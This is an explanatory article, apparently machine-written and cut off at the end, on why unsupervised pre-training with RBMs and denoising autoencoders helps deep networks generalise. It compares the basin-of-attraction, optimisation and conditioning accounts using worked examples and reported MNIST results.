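# Why unsupervised pre-training can help deep networks generalise: the basins-of-attraction account, its rivals and the evidence

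## What unsupervised pre-training is and what needed explaining

Unsupervised pre-training is a way of choosing the starting weights of a neural network. A first round of training fits the weights to inputs alone, such as images of handwritten digits that aren't labelled with the digit they show. A second round, fine-tuning, starts from the weights from the first round and trains the whole network on the labelled task. From 2006 onwards, several groups found that deep networks made fewer mistakes on new data after this two-stage training than after ordinary training from random weights. The method spread quickly, before researchers understood well why it worked. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* that "little is understood about the mechanisms underlying this success", and set out to test the possible explanations.

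### Networks, loss surfaces and basins

The networks in these experiments are stacks of layers, each a row of simple units. A unit multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the total through the sigmoid function, sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Totals of −2, 0 and 2 give 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. A whole layer with inputs x, weight matrix W and biases c computes the outputs h = sigmoid(c + Wx). Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and in the literature of the time a network with three or four of them counted as deep. The output layer of a classifier is usually a softmax layer, which turns its totals into class probabilities that sum to 1.

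Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. For classification, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the training examples. For a fixed training set, the loss depends only on the weights, so one can picture it as a landscape where each point on the ground is a complete setting of the weights and the height at that point is the loss. A real network's landscape has one horizontal direction for each weight, so it can have millions instead of the two we picture. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the slope at the current point and takes a small step downhill. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope from one example or a small batch at a time, so its path jitters and depends on the order of the examples.

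A minimum is a point from which no small step leads downhill. The landscape of a network with hidden layers has a great many minima. The basin of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting weights from which a given descent procedure ends at that minimum, or at the connected set of minima to which it belongs. In practice nobody can check that training has reached a true minimum, so Erhan and colleagues use the term "apparent local minimum" for a point where gradient descent makes no further visible progress.

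The goal of training is low error on examples the network did not train on. Training error is the share of mistakes on the training set, and test error is the share on a separate set. A network with enough weights can reach almost zero training error and still have high test error, which is called overfitting. A regulariser is anything in training that lowers test error by limiting which solutions training can reach, often while raising training error. Weight decay, a standard example, adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which steers training away from solutions with very large weights.

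### Restricted Boltzmann machines

The method behind the 2006 results trains each layer as a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a two-layer probabilistic model of the inputs. The visible units x stand for the pixels and the hidden units h for features of the image. In the basic version every unit is either on (1) or off (0). Each visible unit connects to each hidden unit, and no unit connects to another in its own layer, which is the restriction in the name. The model gives every joint state of the two layers a probability:

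P(x, h) ∝ exp(h′Wx + b′x + c′h)

Here W holds the weights, b the biases of the visible units and c those of the hidden units, and the prime marks a transpose. A large positive weight Wᵢⱼ raises the probability of states in which hidden unit i and pixel j are on together. The sign ∝ means that the formula leaves out a normalising constant, which is a sum over every possible state of both layers. No computer can compute this sum directly for an image of several hundred pixels.

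The missing connections make up for this. Given the state of one layer, the units of the other are independent of each other, and each has a simple conditional probability:

P(hᵢ = 1 | x) = sigmoid(cᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ)

P(xⱼ = 1 | h) = sigmoid(bⱼ + Σᵢ Wᵢⱼhᵢ)

The RBM's hidden units have the same formula as a sigmoid layer in an ordinary network. This makes the RBM useful for pre-training, because a researcher can fit one to the data and then copy W and c directly into a classifier.

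Fitting the RBM means raising the probability of the training images. The slope of log P(x) with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is the average of hᵢxⱼ with a training image on the visible units, minus the average of hᵢxⱼ when the model runs freely. The first average is easy to compute, but an accurate estimate of the second takes a very long run of sampling back and forth between the layers. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) avoids this long run with contrastive divergence, which starts sampling at the training image and, in its simplest form, stops after a single step.

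A toy example of one update has two pixels, two hidden units, all biases at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. The weights to the two pixels are 1.0 and −1.0 from hidden unit 1, and −0.5 and 0.5 from hidden unit 2. The training image is x = (1, 0). The steps follow Hinton's (2010) recommendation in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines* to sample binary hidden states when the data drive the hidden units and to use probabilities everywhere else.

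1. The image gives the hidden units totals of 1.0 and −0.5, hence probabilities of 0.731 and 0.378. Suppose that the random draw turns unit 1 on and leaves unit 2 off.
2. From h = (1, 0), the pixels get totals of 1.0 and −1.0. The reconstructed image is (0.731, 0.269).
3. The reconstruction gives the hidden units probabilities of 0.614 and 0.442.
4. Each weight moves by 0.1 times the difference between two products: hidden probability times pixel value with the image in place, minus the same product with the reconstruction in place.

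| Weight | Before | Product, image | Product, reconstruction | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1, pixel 1 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.449 | +0.0283 | 1.0283 |
| Hidden 1, pixel 2 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.165 | −0.0165 | −1.0165 |
| Hidden 2, pixel 1 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.323 | +0.0054 | −0.4946 |
| Hidden 2, pixel 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.119 | −0.0119 | 0.4881 |

The update raises the weights to the lit pixel and lowers the weights to the dark one. The biases follow the same rule, with the values of single units in place of products, so the bias of pixel 1 goes up by 0.027 and that of pixel 2 goes down by the same amount. This machine has only 16 joint states, so we can calculate exactly that the probability of the image (1, 0) rises from 0.339 to 0.354. Real problems have too many states for this check. The rule works well enough in practice, although Hinton's guide calls it a crude approximation to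 the true gradient and cites a result by Sutskever and Tieleman that it does not follow the gradient of any function.

### Denoising autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, the network may learn to copy the input without learning useful features. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) prevented this by damaging the input before feeding it to the network.

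For each training image x, the procedure picks a fixed fraction of the pixels at random and sets them to 0, which gives a corrupted image x̃. The encoder computes hidden values h = sigmoid(c + Wx̃). The decoder then computes a reconstruction x̂ = sigmoid(b + W′h). It uses the encoder's own matrix, transposed, an arrangement known as tied weights (optional in the original work, and common). The loss compares the reconstruction with the clean image, not with the damaged one:

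L(x, x̂) = −Σⱼ (xⱼ log x̂ⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) log(1 − x̂ⱼ))

This is the cross-entropy loss. A pixel whose true value is 1 adds 0.11 to the loss if the network rebuilds it as 0.9, and 2.30 if the network rebuilds it as 0.1. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts W, b and c to reduce the loss, and each image is damaged afresh every time it is used.

The network can fill in a missing pixel only from the pixels that remain, so its hidden units have to learn how pixels depend on one another. Vincent and colleagues saw this in the weights. With no corruption, many hidden units ended up with nearly uniform grey weight patterns. As the corruption increased, more of them became detectors of pen strokes and then of larger parts of digits.

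### Stacking the layers

Both methods train a single layer. The way to a deep network is greedy, in the sense that each layer learns to model its own input without regard to the layers that will come on top:

1. Train the first layer on the raw inputs, as an RBM or as a denoising autoencoder.
2. Freeze it, run every training input through it and collect the outputs. For a denoising autoencoder these inputs are clean, since the corruption serves only to train the layer.
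3. Train the next layer on those outputs as though they were the data, and repeat for as many layers as the network needs.
4. Add an output layer on top.
5. Fine-tune all the layers together on the labelled examples, with ordinary gradient descent on the classification loss.

The final classifier does not use the decoders. Erhan and colleagues pre-trained each layer for 50 passes through the data, then made 50 passes with labels. Their main data set was MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. These experiments did not depend on extra data, although the usual argument for learning without labels is that unlabelled data are cheap and plentiful. In *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) say that they used the same training set for both phases of their own experiments.

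### The results of 2006 and after

Before 2006, fully connected networks gained little from having more than one or two hidden layers. In *Exploring Strategies for Training Deep Neural Networks*, Larochelle, Bengio and colleagues (2009) wrote that gradient descent from random weights appeared to get stuck in poor solutions. The known exception was the convolutional network, a more specialised design for images, which Yann LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989. Most researchers worked on shallow models.

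Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, changed that. Their network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and about 1.7 million weights. Greedy training, with 30 passes through the data for each layer, took a few hours per layer and gave a test error of 2.49% on MNIST. Further tuning of all the layers together reduced this to 1.25%, after about a week of training in total. The best ordinary networks not designed specifically for images had errors of 1.51% and 1.53%, and a support vector machine (the leading shallow method of the day) had an error of 1.4%.

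That result is weaker evidence on the present question than its fame suggests. The gap between 1.25% and 1.51% is 26 images out of 10,000, about the same as the margin of error (±0.22 points) that Vincent and colleagues later gave for MNIST scores of this size. Unlike an ordinary classifier, the network had a top layer that learned from images and labels together. The final tuning improved the network as a generator of image-label pairs, whereas fine-tuning in the present sense would have trained it only to predict the label. *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, gives a closer match. It credits Hinton and Salakhutdinov with an error of 1.15%, improved to 1.0%, for a network that first learned from unlabelled digits and then had gentle supervised training. Supervised training alone gave 1.6%.

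The theory in the 2006 paper did not settle why the method helped either. Hinton and colleagues proved that adding a layer, and training it well enough, never lowers a lower bound on the probability that the model gives to the data. The proof assumes exact maximum-likelihood learning, and they acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds with contrastive divergence. More importantly, the bound concerns how well the network models images, and a better model of images is not necessarily a better classifier of them.

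The effect was clear on harder tasks. Vincent and colleagues (2010) trained networks with three hidden layers on 10,000 images of rotated digits laid over patches of photographs. Test error was 43.76% after pre-training with stacked denoising autoencoders, 47.39% with stacked RBMs and 51.93% with stacked autoencoders without corruption. A network of the same depth trained from random weights had an error above 89%, hardly better than guessing among ten digits. On digits over random noise, RBMs did much better than denoising autoencoders, with an error of 6.73% against 10.30%. Whatever makes pre-training work is therefore not specific to either of these two main methods.

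To address the worry that earlier comparisons rested on one or a few random starts, Erhan and colleagues trained up to 400 networks per configuration on MNIST, each from a different random seed. With pre-training, the typical test error fell steadily from one hidden layer to four, but performance got worse at five. Without pre-training, the error rose beyond two layers and varied increasingly from seed to seed, and they could not train five-layer networks effectively.

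### The modern form

Layer-by-layer pre-training has largely gone out of use, but training on unlabelled data first has become standard. In self-supervised pre-training, all the layers train together to predict hidden or later parts of the network's input. A language model predicts the next word (more exactly, the next fragment of a word), and an image model may fill in masked patches. This closely resembles the denoising autoencoder, whose masking noise Vincent and colleagues had already described as creating blanks for the network to fill in.

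The differences matter a lot, though, for explaining why pre-training helps. A modern network starts pre-training with random weights in every layer and trains all the layers together, which people struggled to do with deep sigmoid networks before 2006. Its pre-training data is also far larger than any labelled set used later. Large language models learn from trillions of words, whereas the MNIST digit networks used the same 60,000 images for both pre-training and supervised training. A modern model may therefore do better because it has seen more data, but that can't explain why pre-training helped on MNIST.

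People also often use modern models without fine-tuning them, either by describing the task in a prompt or by freezing the network and fitting a small classifier to its outputs. Neither method trains the pre-trained weights on the labelled loss, so the basins-of-attraction account doesn't apply. Findings on modern models bear on the older question most directly when researchers fine-tune the whole network and examine where its weights end up, ideally comparing them with those of the same network trained from a random start.

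### The puzzle

In the digit experiments, the pre-trained and randomly initialised networks have the same layers and units, and supervised training uses the same labelled examples, loss and descent procedure for both. They therefore share the same loss landscape, so every solution the pre-trained network finds also exists for the randomly initialised one, which fails to reach it. Fine-tuning adds no penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights, so gradient descent can undo the effects of pre-training. Yet the difference in test error persists to the end of training.

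The pre-trained and ordinary networks differed in slightly more than their starting weights. Erhan and colleagues chose the learning rate, layer width and strength of weight decay separately for each kind, by error on a validation set (a third set of examples, kept for such choices). The pre-trained networks on MNIST also had extra passes through the images. In a later experiment with a practically unlimited supply of digits, the same group gave each kind of network 10 million updates. For the pre-trained network, 2.5 million of these were without labels and 7.5 million with them; the ordinary network had labels throughout. The tuning does not obviously favour either kind, and these differences seem unlikely to account for the effect of pre-training.

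It is also surprising that pre-training gives a good starting point, because it uses no labels. The lecture slides by Hinton and colleagues give an example where one would expect it not to help. If the label records whether the number of lit pixels is even or odd, learning what images usually look like has no obvious use. For digits, it is plausible that the learned features are useful, because the strokes that explain the pixels also determine which digit it is. But that does not explain why gradient descent with 60,000 labels fails to find equally good features from a random start.

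In *Reducing the dimensionality of data with neural networks* (2006), Hinton and Salakhutdinov observed that gradient descent on deep autoencoders works well only from weights close to a good solution. Starting weights can be good in several ways. They may lie in a basin whose minima generalise better, the view Erhan and colleagues later defended. They may let gradient descent reach a lower training error, as Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2007. Or they may merely have a suitable size and spread, in which case a well-chosen random start should do just as well as pre-training.

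## The basin account: a starting point that acts as a regulariser

Erhan and colleagues explain the lower test error by the place where fine-tuning begins: a basin whose minima generalise better, which gradient descent then does not leave. The start limits which solutions training can reach, so it works as a regulariser. In its strongest form, the argument is a chain of five claims:

1. The loss has many minima that fit the training data about equally well but differ in test error.
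2. Weights grow during training. This makes sigmoid units more nonlinear and makes it harder to move from one basin to another.
3. The early updates therefore decide the basin in which training ends.
4. Pre-training makes these early updates follow P(X), the probability distribution of the inputs, without regard to the labels.
5. Features that capture P(X) also help to predict P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. The basin that pre-training selects therefore has minima with lower test error.

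### How early updates could fix the outcome

Minima that fit the training set equally well can differ in test error because a deep network can reach low training error even when its lower layers have failed to learn useful features. The lower layers have to supply useful features, and the upper layers have to use them well. But as Erhan and colleagues point out, the top two layers can fit the training set by themselves if they have enough units, even when the features below them are poor.

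Later work shows directly that such minima exist. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, trained image classifiers with an extra loss term that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. These "poisoned" networks still reached low training loss but generalised worse than ordinary ones.

The second claim rests on the shape of the sigmoid function. If a unit's totals stay between −0.2 and 0.2, its outputs run from 0.45 to 0.55 and lie almost exactly on a straight line. A stack of such layers computes something close to a linear function, however deep it is. If the weights grow 25-fold, the same inputs give totals between −5 and 5 and outputs between 0.007 and 0.993, so the unit behaves more like a switch. The slope of the sigmoid at a total of 5 is about 1/38 of its slope at 0, which weakens the signal gradient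 descent uses to change the unit. Erhan and colleagues argue that growing weights give the loss landscape more peaks, troughs and plateaus, which makes it harder for gradient descent to move far.

An invented example with two weights, a and b, shows how an early change can matter more than a late one. Suppose the network predicts the product ab, the correct answer is 1 and the loss is (1 − ab)². From a = b = 0.1, gradient descent with small steps raises both weights to 1. If we lower a by 0.3 at the start, to −0.2, both weights end up negative. If we lower a by the same 0.3 at the end, to 0.7, both stay positive and the product returns to 1. The two solutions here make the same prediction, but different basins of a deep network can contain different functions.

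Pre-training makes the weights larger, so on the basin account it has largely determined the network's basin before fine-tuning starts. Large weights alone would not help, since they could just as well trap the network in a poor basin. The weights must also be arranged to suit the data.

The claim that descent stays in its basin is partly true by definition, since gradient descent with tiny steps and a fixed training set can't leave the basin where it starts. Real training uses noisy slope estimates and finite steps, which might carry the weights across a boundary. The account assumes that this doesn't happen in practice. It also assumes that pre-trained and random starts lie in different basins, which isn't true by definition.

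The account does not need true local minima, though. In *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, Bengio (2012) calls the apparent minima "effective local minima" and allows that a more powerful training procedure could sometimes escape them. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), two of whom were on the 2010 team, go further. In the textbook chapter *Representation Learning*, they write that researchers no longer consider local minima a serious problem, and that standard training usually doesn't end at a critical point (a point where the slope is zero). They still think that pre-training may start a network in a region it could not otherwise reach. That region might be surrounded by places where small batches give very noisy estimates of the slope, or where gradient descent can take only very small steps, so it need not be a valley with a minimum at the bottom.

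### When the inputs are informative about the labels

The first four claims explain why pre-training has a lasting effect, but not why the effect is good. It is good only if the features that explain the inputs are also useful for predicting the labels. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in their review *Representation Learning*, state this as an assumption about the world: some of the factors that explain the inputs also explain much about the labels.

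Goodfellow and colleagues describe two extreme cases. If the inputs are spread uniformly, seeing more of them gives no information about how they relate to the labels, and pre-training can't help. If the inputs form well-separated clusters, one for each class, a good model of P(X) finds the clusters without any labels, and one labelled example per class is then enough to name them. Handwritten digits, with their shared strokes, are plausibly closer to the second case.

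Pre-training may miss the relevant factor even when the inputs contain it. In an example from the textbook chapter, an autoencoder for a robotics task left a ping-pong ball out of its reconstructions. The task depended on the ball, but the ball covered so few pixels that it hardly affected the squared error. The same chapter cites a study by Ma and colleagues (2015) on predicting chemical activity, in which pre-training was slightly harmful on average but helped significantly on many tasks.

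This weakness leads to a testable prediction about hidden layer size. Erhan and colleagues suggest that only a small part of the variation in the inputs may matter for the label. A wide layer has room for many features, so some will probably be relevant. A narrow layer may use all its units on variation irrelevant to the label, and pre-training should then do harm.

### A prior over basins

Erhan and colleagues also put the idea into a formula. They assume that the weights θ lie in some bounded region, and divide this region into basins R₁, R₂ and so on, which don't overlap. Each basin Rₖ has three numbers attached to it:

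- vₖ is its volume.
- rₖ is the probability that random starting weights land in it.
- πₖ is the probability that the weights land in it after pre-training.

The starting procedure then defines a prior, that is, a probability density over weights before any training on labels:

P(θ) with pre-training = Σₖ 1[θ ∈ Rₖ] πₖ/vₖ

P(θ) without pre-training = Σₖ 1[θ ∈ Rₖ] rₖ/vₖ

The indicator 1[θ ∈ Rₖ] equals 1 if θ lies in basin k and 0 otherwise, so only one term of each sum is non-zero. Dividing by vₖ spreads each basin's probability evenly over its volume. The corresponding penalty is −log P(θ), which is high in basins that the starting procedure rarely reaches relative to their size.

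The following invented example has three basins with a total volume of 1. Random starts land in each basin in proportion to its volume, so r = v. Pre-training favours the smallest basin, which also has the lowest test error.

| Basin | v and r | π | Test error | Density π/v | Penalty −log(π/v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4% | 8 | −2.08 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.8% | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 2.0% | 0.083 | 2.48 |

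With random starts, the expected test error is 0.1 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.88%. With pre-training, it is 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.15 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 2.0 = 1.49%. The basins and their test errors are the same, so the whole gain comes from landing in the first basin more often. Without pre-training, the density is 1 and the penalty is 0 in every basin, so no basin is favoured relative to its size. The negative penalty in the table has no special meaning, since only the differences between penalties matter.

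The penalty is constant inside each basin, so its slope there is zero and it affects fine-tuning only through the choice of starting point. This is the main difference from an ordinary prior, whose influence shrinks as data accumulate. If we added the penalty to the training loss in the usual way, the gap of 4.56 between basins 1 and 3 would be spread over all the training examples. With 60,000 images, this comes to less than 0.0001 per image, which a tiny difference in fit would outweigh. Pre-training instead starts 80% of networks in basin 1, and that share stays the same however many labelled examples are used, provided that training never crosses a boundary and the basins do not change. Erhan and colleagues note that the basins do depend on the training set, but less so as it grows.

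The example gives random starts a one-in-ten chance of landing in the best basin, so about 40 of 400 random seeds should do as well as a typical pre-trained network. Bengio makes a stronger claim, writing that the better minima "do not appear to be reachable by chance alone". In the formula, rₖ would then be close to zero for the basins that pre-training finds.

### What nobody can compute

Erhan and colleagues warn that the formula is "just an illustration", because they cannot calculate πₖ or vₖ. The even spread within each basin is also a simplification. In their experiments, each random starting weight lies between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. For a unit that receives all 784 pixels of a digit image, the limits are ±0.036. Random starts are therefore concentrated in a small area around zero, and rₖ need not be close to vₖ.

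In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) define the probability that an optimiser, started from random weights, ends at a given function with no training errors. They interpret this probability as the size of the function's basin of attraction, so it is closely related to rₖ. Scherlis and Belrose instead estimate the volume of the region around a trained network's weights in which its behaviour hardly changes. For a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate that the chance that randomly drawn weights fall in this region is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

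That volume is not vₖ, since a basin of attraction also includes distant starting points where the network performs badly until it is trained. Scherlis and Belrose leave measuring these points to future work. The estimates also tend to be too low. The usual method measures the distance from the trained network, in random directions, at which the loss rises too much. As *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains, this captures only the part of the low-loss region that straight lines from the trained network can reach.

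Even so, this work raises a difficulty for the basin account. In the invented example, random starts do badly because the largest basin has the worst test error. Chiang and colleagues (2022) proposed the opposite, known as the volume hypothesis, in which solutions that generalise well take up more of weight space, so ordinary training tends to find them. The results of Scherlis and Belrose fit this hypothesis, because their poisoned networks had smaller volumes around them than the ordinary ones. If the same held for basins of attraction in the deep sigmoid networks of 2010, random starts should usually have found good solutions. The conflict isn't decisive, since Scherlis and Belrose compared ordinary networks with deliberately poisoned ones, on modern architectures, and did not test pre-training. But for the first claim in the chain to hold, poor minima must not only exist but also be where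 random starts often land.

### A case where the penalty is exact

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) calculate the penalty that pre-training imposes in a simple kind of network, the diagonal linear network. Such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but builds each coefficient from products of two weights, one from each layer. After pre-training, they keep what the first layer has learned and reset the second. They also balance the weights so that the network's output starts again at zero.

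When there are fewer examples than inputs, many sets of coefficients fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. The theorem identifies the one that gradient descent with vanishingly small steps will choose. It is the one with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty on each input's coefficient depends on the coefficient β̂ that the same input had after pre-training. In one limiting case the total is simply

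Σ β²/|β̂|

where β is the new coefficient and the sum runs over all inputs. Relying on an input that mattered in pre-training costs little, and relying on a neglected one costs a lot. The general formula gives a similar picture for starting weights of the size used in many of the paper's simulations. A new coefficient of 1 has a penalty of 0.078 if the old coefficient was 3.16, and of 2.95 if the old coefficient was 0.

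This strongly supports the idea that a starting point can act as a regulariser. It supports the idea of basins less strongly, because the penalty changes smoothly from one solution to the next and does not jump at a boundary. In this model, pre-training has a lasting effect on the solution even though nothing traps the weights. Pre-training here also uses labels, unlike the 2006 method.

In this theory, unlike in the 2010 account, whether a network benefits from what it learned in pre-training can depend on the scale of its weights. If the weights are very large before pre-training, or if the second layer restarts with very large weights, the penalty becomes an ordinary one on the squared coefficients, and the pre-training task does not affect it. Weight scale is also central to the conditioning account.

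### Early stopping and weight penalties

Early stopping regularises a network without a penalty. It ends training before the training loss stops falling, usually when the error on a validation set begins to rise, so the weights can move only a limited distance from where they started. Erhan and colleagues note that the number of steps τ times the learning rate η acts like the inverse of a penalty strength.

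One can check this by hand for a single weight with a quadratic loss. Let the weight start at 0, let w* be its best value and let h be the curvature of the loss. After τ steps with learning rate η, gradient descent has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)^τ of the way to w*. An L2 penalty (λ/2)w², as used in weight decay, leaves the weight at a fraction h/(h + λ) of w*. With η = 0.01, τ = 100 and λ = 1/(τη) = 1, a weight with h = 0.1 gets 9.5% of the way under early stopping and 9.1% under the penalty. A weight with h = 10 gets more than 99.9% of the way under early stopping and 91% under the penalty. Both methods hold back weights with low curvature, which the data barely constrain, and mostly leave the others alone.

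Pre-training resembles early stopping in that the starting point matters and the weights stay near it. However, early stopping limits how long the weights can move, whereas on the basin account the loss landscape confines them. If this account is right, the benefit of pre-training should survive even when fine-tuning runs until it makes no further progress.

L1 and L2 penalties, on the absolute and squared sizes of the weights, also differ from pre-training in that they pull the weights towards zero whatever the data look like. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, weight decay favours simple functions, while pre-training favours features that are useful for the unsupervised task. Pre-training suits problems where the right function is complicated but reflects regularities in the inputs. However, it is harder to control, because it has many settings whose effects on the final classifier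 are difficult to foresee, whereas one number sets the strength of weight decay.

### Where the rival accounts disagree

In the optimisation account, which goes back to Bengio and colleagues' 2007 paper *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, random starts also get stuck near poor solutions, but "poor" means high training loss, and pre-training helps by leading to a solution with lower loss. In the basin account, the pre-trained network can have the same training loss as the randomly started one, or even a higher loss, as long as it does better on new examples.

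On the conditioning account, the particular features that pre-training learns don't matter, so one could shuffle the weights within each layer and lose nothing.

The table shows what to expect if each account were the whole explanation. A loss barrier is how far the loss along the straight line between two sets of weights rises above the average of the losses at the two ends.

| Question | Basin account | Optimisation account | Conditioning account |
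|---|---|---|---|
| Training error with limited labels | Equal or higher after pre-training, with lower test error at the same training loss | Lower after pre-training | The same for pre-trained and well-scaled random starts |
| Advantage with plentiful labels | Lasts | Lasts while random starts get stuck, and goes away with a better optimiser | Goes away once random weights are well scaled |
| Width of the hidden layers | Pre-training helps wide layers and can hurt narrow ones | Pre-training should not hurt at any width | Width matters only through the scale of the weights |
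| Influence of early examples | Greater than that of later ones, and smaller after pre-training | No definite prediction | No definite prediction |
| Where training ends | In separate basins, with a loss barrier between them | In a lower basin, or in the same one sooner | In the same kind of region as from well-scaled random starts |
| Source of the lower test error | Features that reflect P(X) | Lower training loss | Size and spread of the weights |

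Training error can distinguish between the first two accounts only when labelled data are limited. If every update uses a fresh example, the network is in effect minimising its error on new data. A basin with lower test error then also has lower training error, so the two accounts predict the same result.

Several of these effects could also occur together, and Erhan and colleagues say that the optimisation and regularisation explanations do not exclude each other. Saxe and colleagues (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, reviewed results from several papers that used newer optimisers and carefully scaled random weights, and concluded that pre-training still helped both optimisation and regularisation. A drop in training error would therefore not refute the basin account by itself. It would be much stronger evidence against the account if pre-trained and randomly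 started networks shared a basin, or if shuffled weights worked as well as the originals.

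## The optimisation account: pre-training makes deep networks easier to train

Gradient descent trains all the layers of a network at once, but how well each layer learns depends on the others. An upper layer can only combine the features it receives from below, which are close to arbitrary when training starts from random weights. A lower layer learns from an error signal that passes down through the weights above it, which are also arbitrary at the start. On the optimisation account, this mutual dependence makes deep networks hard to train, and pre-training gets around it by training each layer to model its own input, so a layer can learn something useful before the layers above it do.

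A chain of single units without sigmoids shows why depth makes training harder. The output is the input times w₁w₂…w_L, and the slope of the loss with respect to any one weight is proportional to the product of all the others. If every weight starts at 0.1, that product is 0.1 with two layers, 0.00001 with six and 10⁻¹¹ with twelve. Real layers have many units whose contributions add up, so the decline is usually gentler. But Martens (2010) describes the same problem in full networks in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*. Depending on the size of the starting weights, the slopes shrink or grow very large as they are passed back from the output, and the layers far from the output become almost impossible to train.

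### The 20-unit test

Bengio and colleagues concluded in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* that pre-training "mostly helps the optimization". Their main evidence comes from two rounds of experiments on MNIST. The deep networks had three hidden layers, and a shallow network used for comparison had one. In the first round, they chose the layer widths on a validation set, usually settling on 500 to 1,000 units. In the second, they cut the top hidden layer to 20 units.

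Alongside RBMs and autoencoders, they tried a greedy method that uses labels. It trains each new layer as the hidden layer of a small classifier, then discards the classifier's output layer and keeps the hidden weights as the starting point.

| Starting weights | Training error, wide top | Test error, wide top | Training error, 20 units | Test error, 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBM pre-training | 0% | 1.2% | 0% | 1.5% |
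| Autoencoder pre-training | 0% | 1.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Greedy pre-training with labels | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Random, deep | 0.004% | 2.4% | 0.59% | 2.2% |
| Random, shallow | 0.004% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

The results with wide layers seem to count against the optimisation account. The randomly initialised network reached a training error of 0.004%, or two images in 50,000, so it had fitted the training set almost perfectly. Bengio and colleagues call this "troubling". Their explanation, which the basin account also relies on, is that a wide top hidden layer and the output layer can fit the training set by themselves, even on poor features.

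The top layer was limited to 20 units so that the network could fit the data only if the layers below supplied good features. Pre-trained networks still reached zero training error, whereas the randomly initialised deep network got stuck at 0.59%, and its results varied widely between starts.

The paper's results fit the optimisation account better than it spells out. In the 20-unit networks, the gap between test and training error is 1.5 points after RBM pre-training, 1.6 after autoencoder pre-training and 1.6 from a random start. Pre-training therefore lowers test error by about as much as it lowers training error, so regularisation can explain little of the improvement.

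The same table also holds the best evidence against the account. Greedy pre-training with labels solved the optimisation problem, reaching zero training error even at 20 units, yet its test error was 1.9%, about midway between the RBMs (1.5%) and the random start (2.2%). Bengio and colleagues suggest that this method is too greedy, because a layer trained only to help a small classifier may discard information that later layers could use. This is plausible, but it concerns the quality of the features, not how easily gradient descent fits the training set.

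The results from random initialisation also fit the optimisation account poorly. When the top layer was made smaller, test error fell slightly, from 2.4% to 2.2%, although training error rose to about 150 times its previous level. Erhan and colleagues later reran the 20-unit test without early stopping, which changes how the training errors should be interpreted.

Small differences in this table deserve some caution. Bengio and colleagues regard anything above 0.1 points as statistically significant, but the test error for the wide RBM network is 1.4% in the paper's August 2006 technical report version and 1.2% in the published version. They also ran fewer experiments with RBMs, which were slower to train.

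On one other task, pre-training lowered the training error without any special limit on the top layer. The task was to classify next month's return on a cotton futures contract from 13 averages of past returns, with 3,135 training examples. A randomly initialised deep network had a training error of 45.2% and a test error of 43.0%. Pre-training with an RBM adapted to real-valued inputs reduced these to 35.7% and 35.8%. Also using the labels to pre-train the first layer reduced them to 27.5% and 31.4%. A standard RBM, whose binary input units suit such data badly, hardly changed the training error (44.0%) and raised the test error to 45.0%.

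Pre-training made optimisation easier on the first task, but only when it modelled the inputs properly. On a second task, predicting the age of abalone shellfish, random initialisation did as well as pre-training.

### Deep autoencoders

A deep autoencoder is a cleaner test because it has a bottleneck in the middle. All the information the decoder receives about an image has to pass through a few code units, so fitting the upper layers cannot make up for poor features in the encoder.

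Hinton and Salakhutdinov tested pre-training on a deep autoencoder in *Reducing the dimensionality of data with neural networks*, using synthetic images of curves. Three random points define each curve, so six numbers are enough to describe an image of 784 pixels. The encoder narrowed from 784 inputs through layers of 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 units to a code of six, and the decoder mirrored it. After pre-training with RBMs, fine-tuning made rapid progress. When the same network started from small random weights, it made no progress in 500 passes through the data and ended up producing the average training image for every input.

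The published learning curves show error only on test images. But a network that produces the same output for every image must also fit the training set poorly. This is underfitting, whereas a regulariser reduces overfitting.

The benefit of pre-training depended on depth, as one would expect from the optimisation account. An autoencoder with a single hidden layer of 532 units on either side of the code could learn from random weights, and pre-training only made it learn much faster. The pre-training itself took less time than ten iterations of fine-tuning. An autoencoder with six layers of weights on each side learned only with pre-training.

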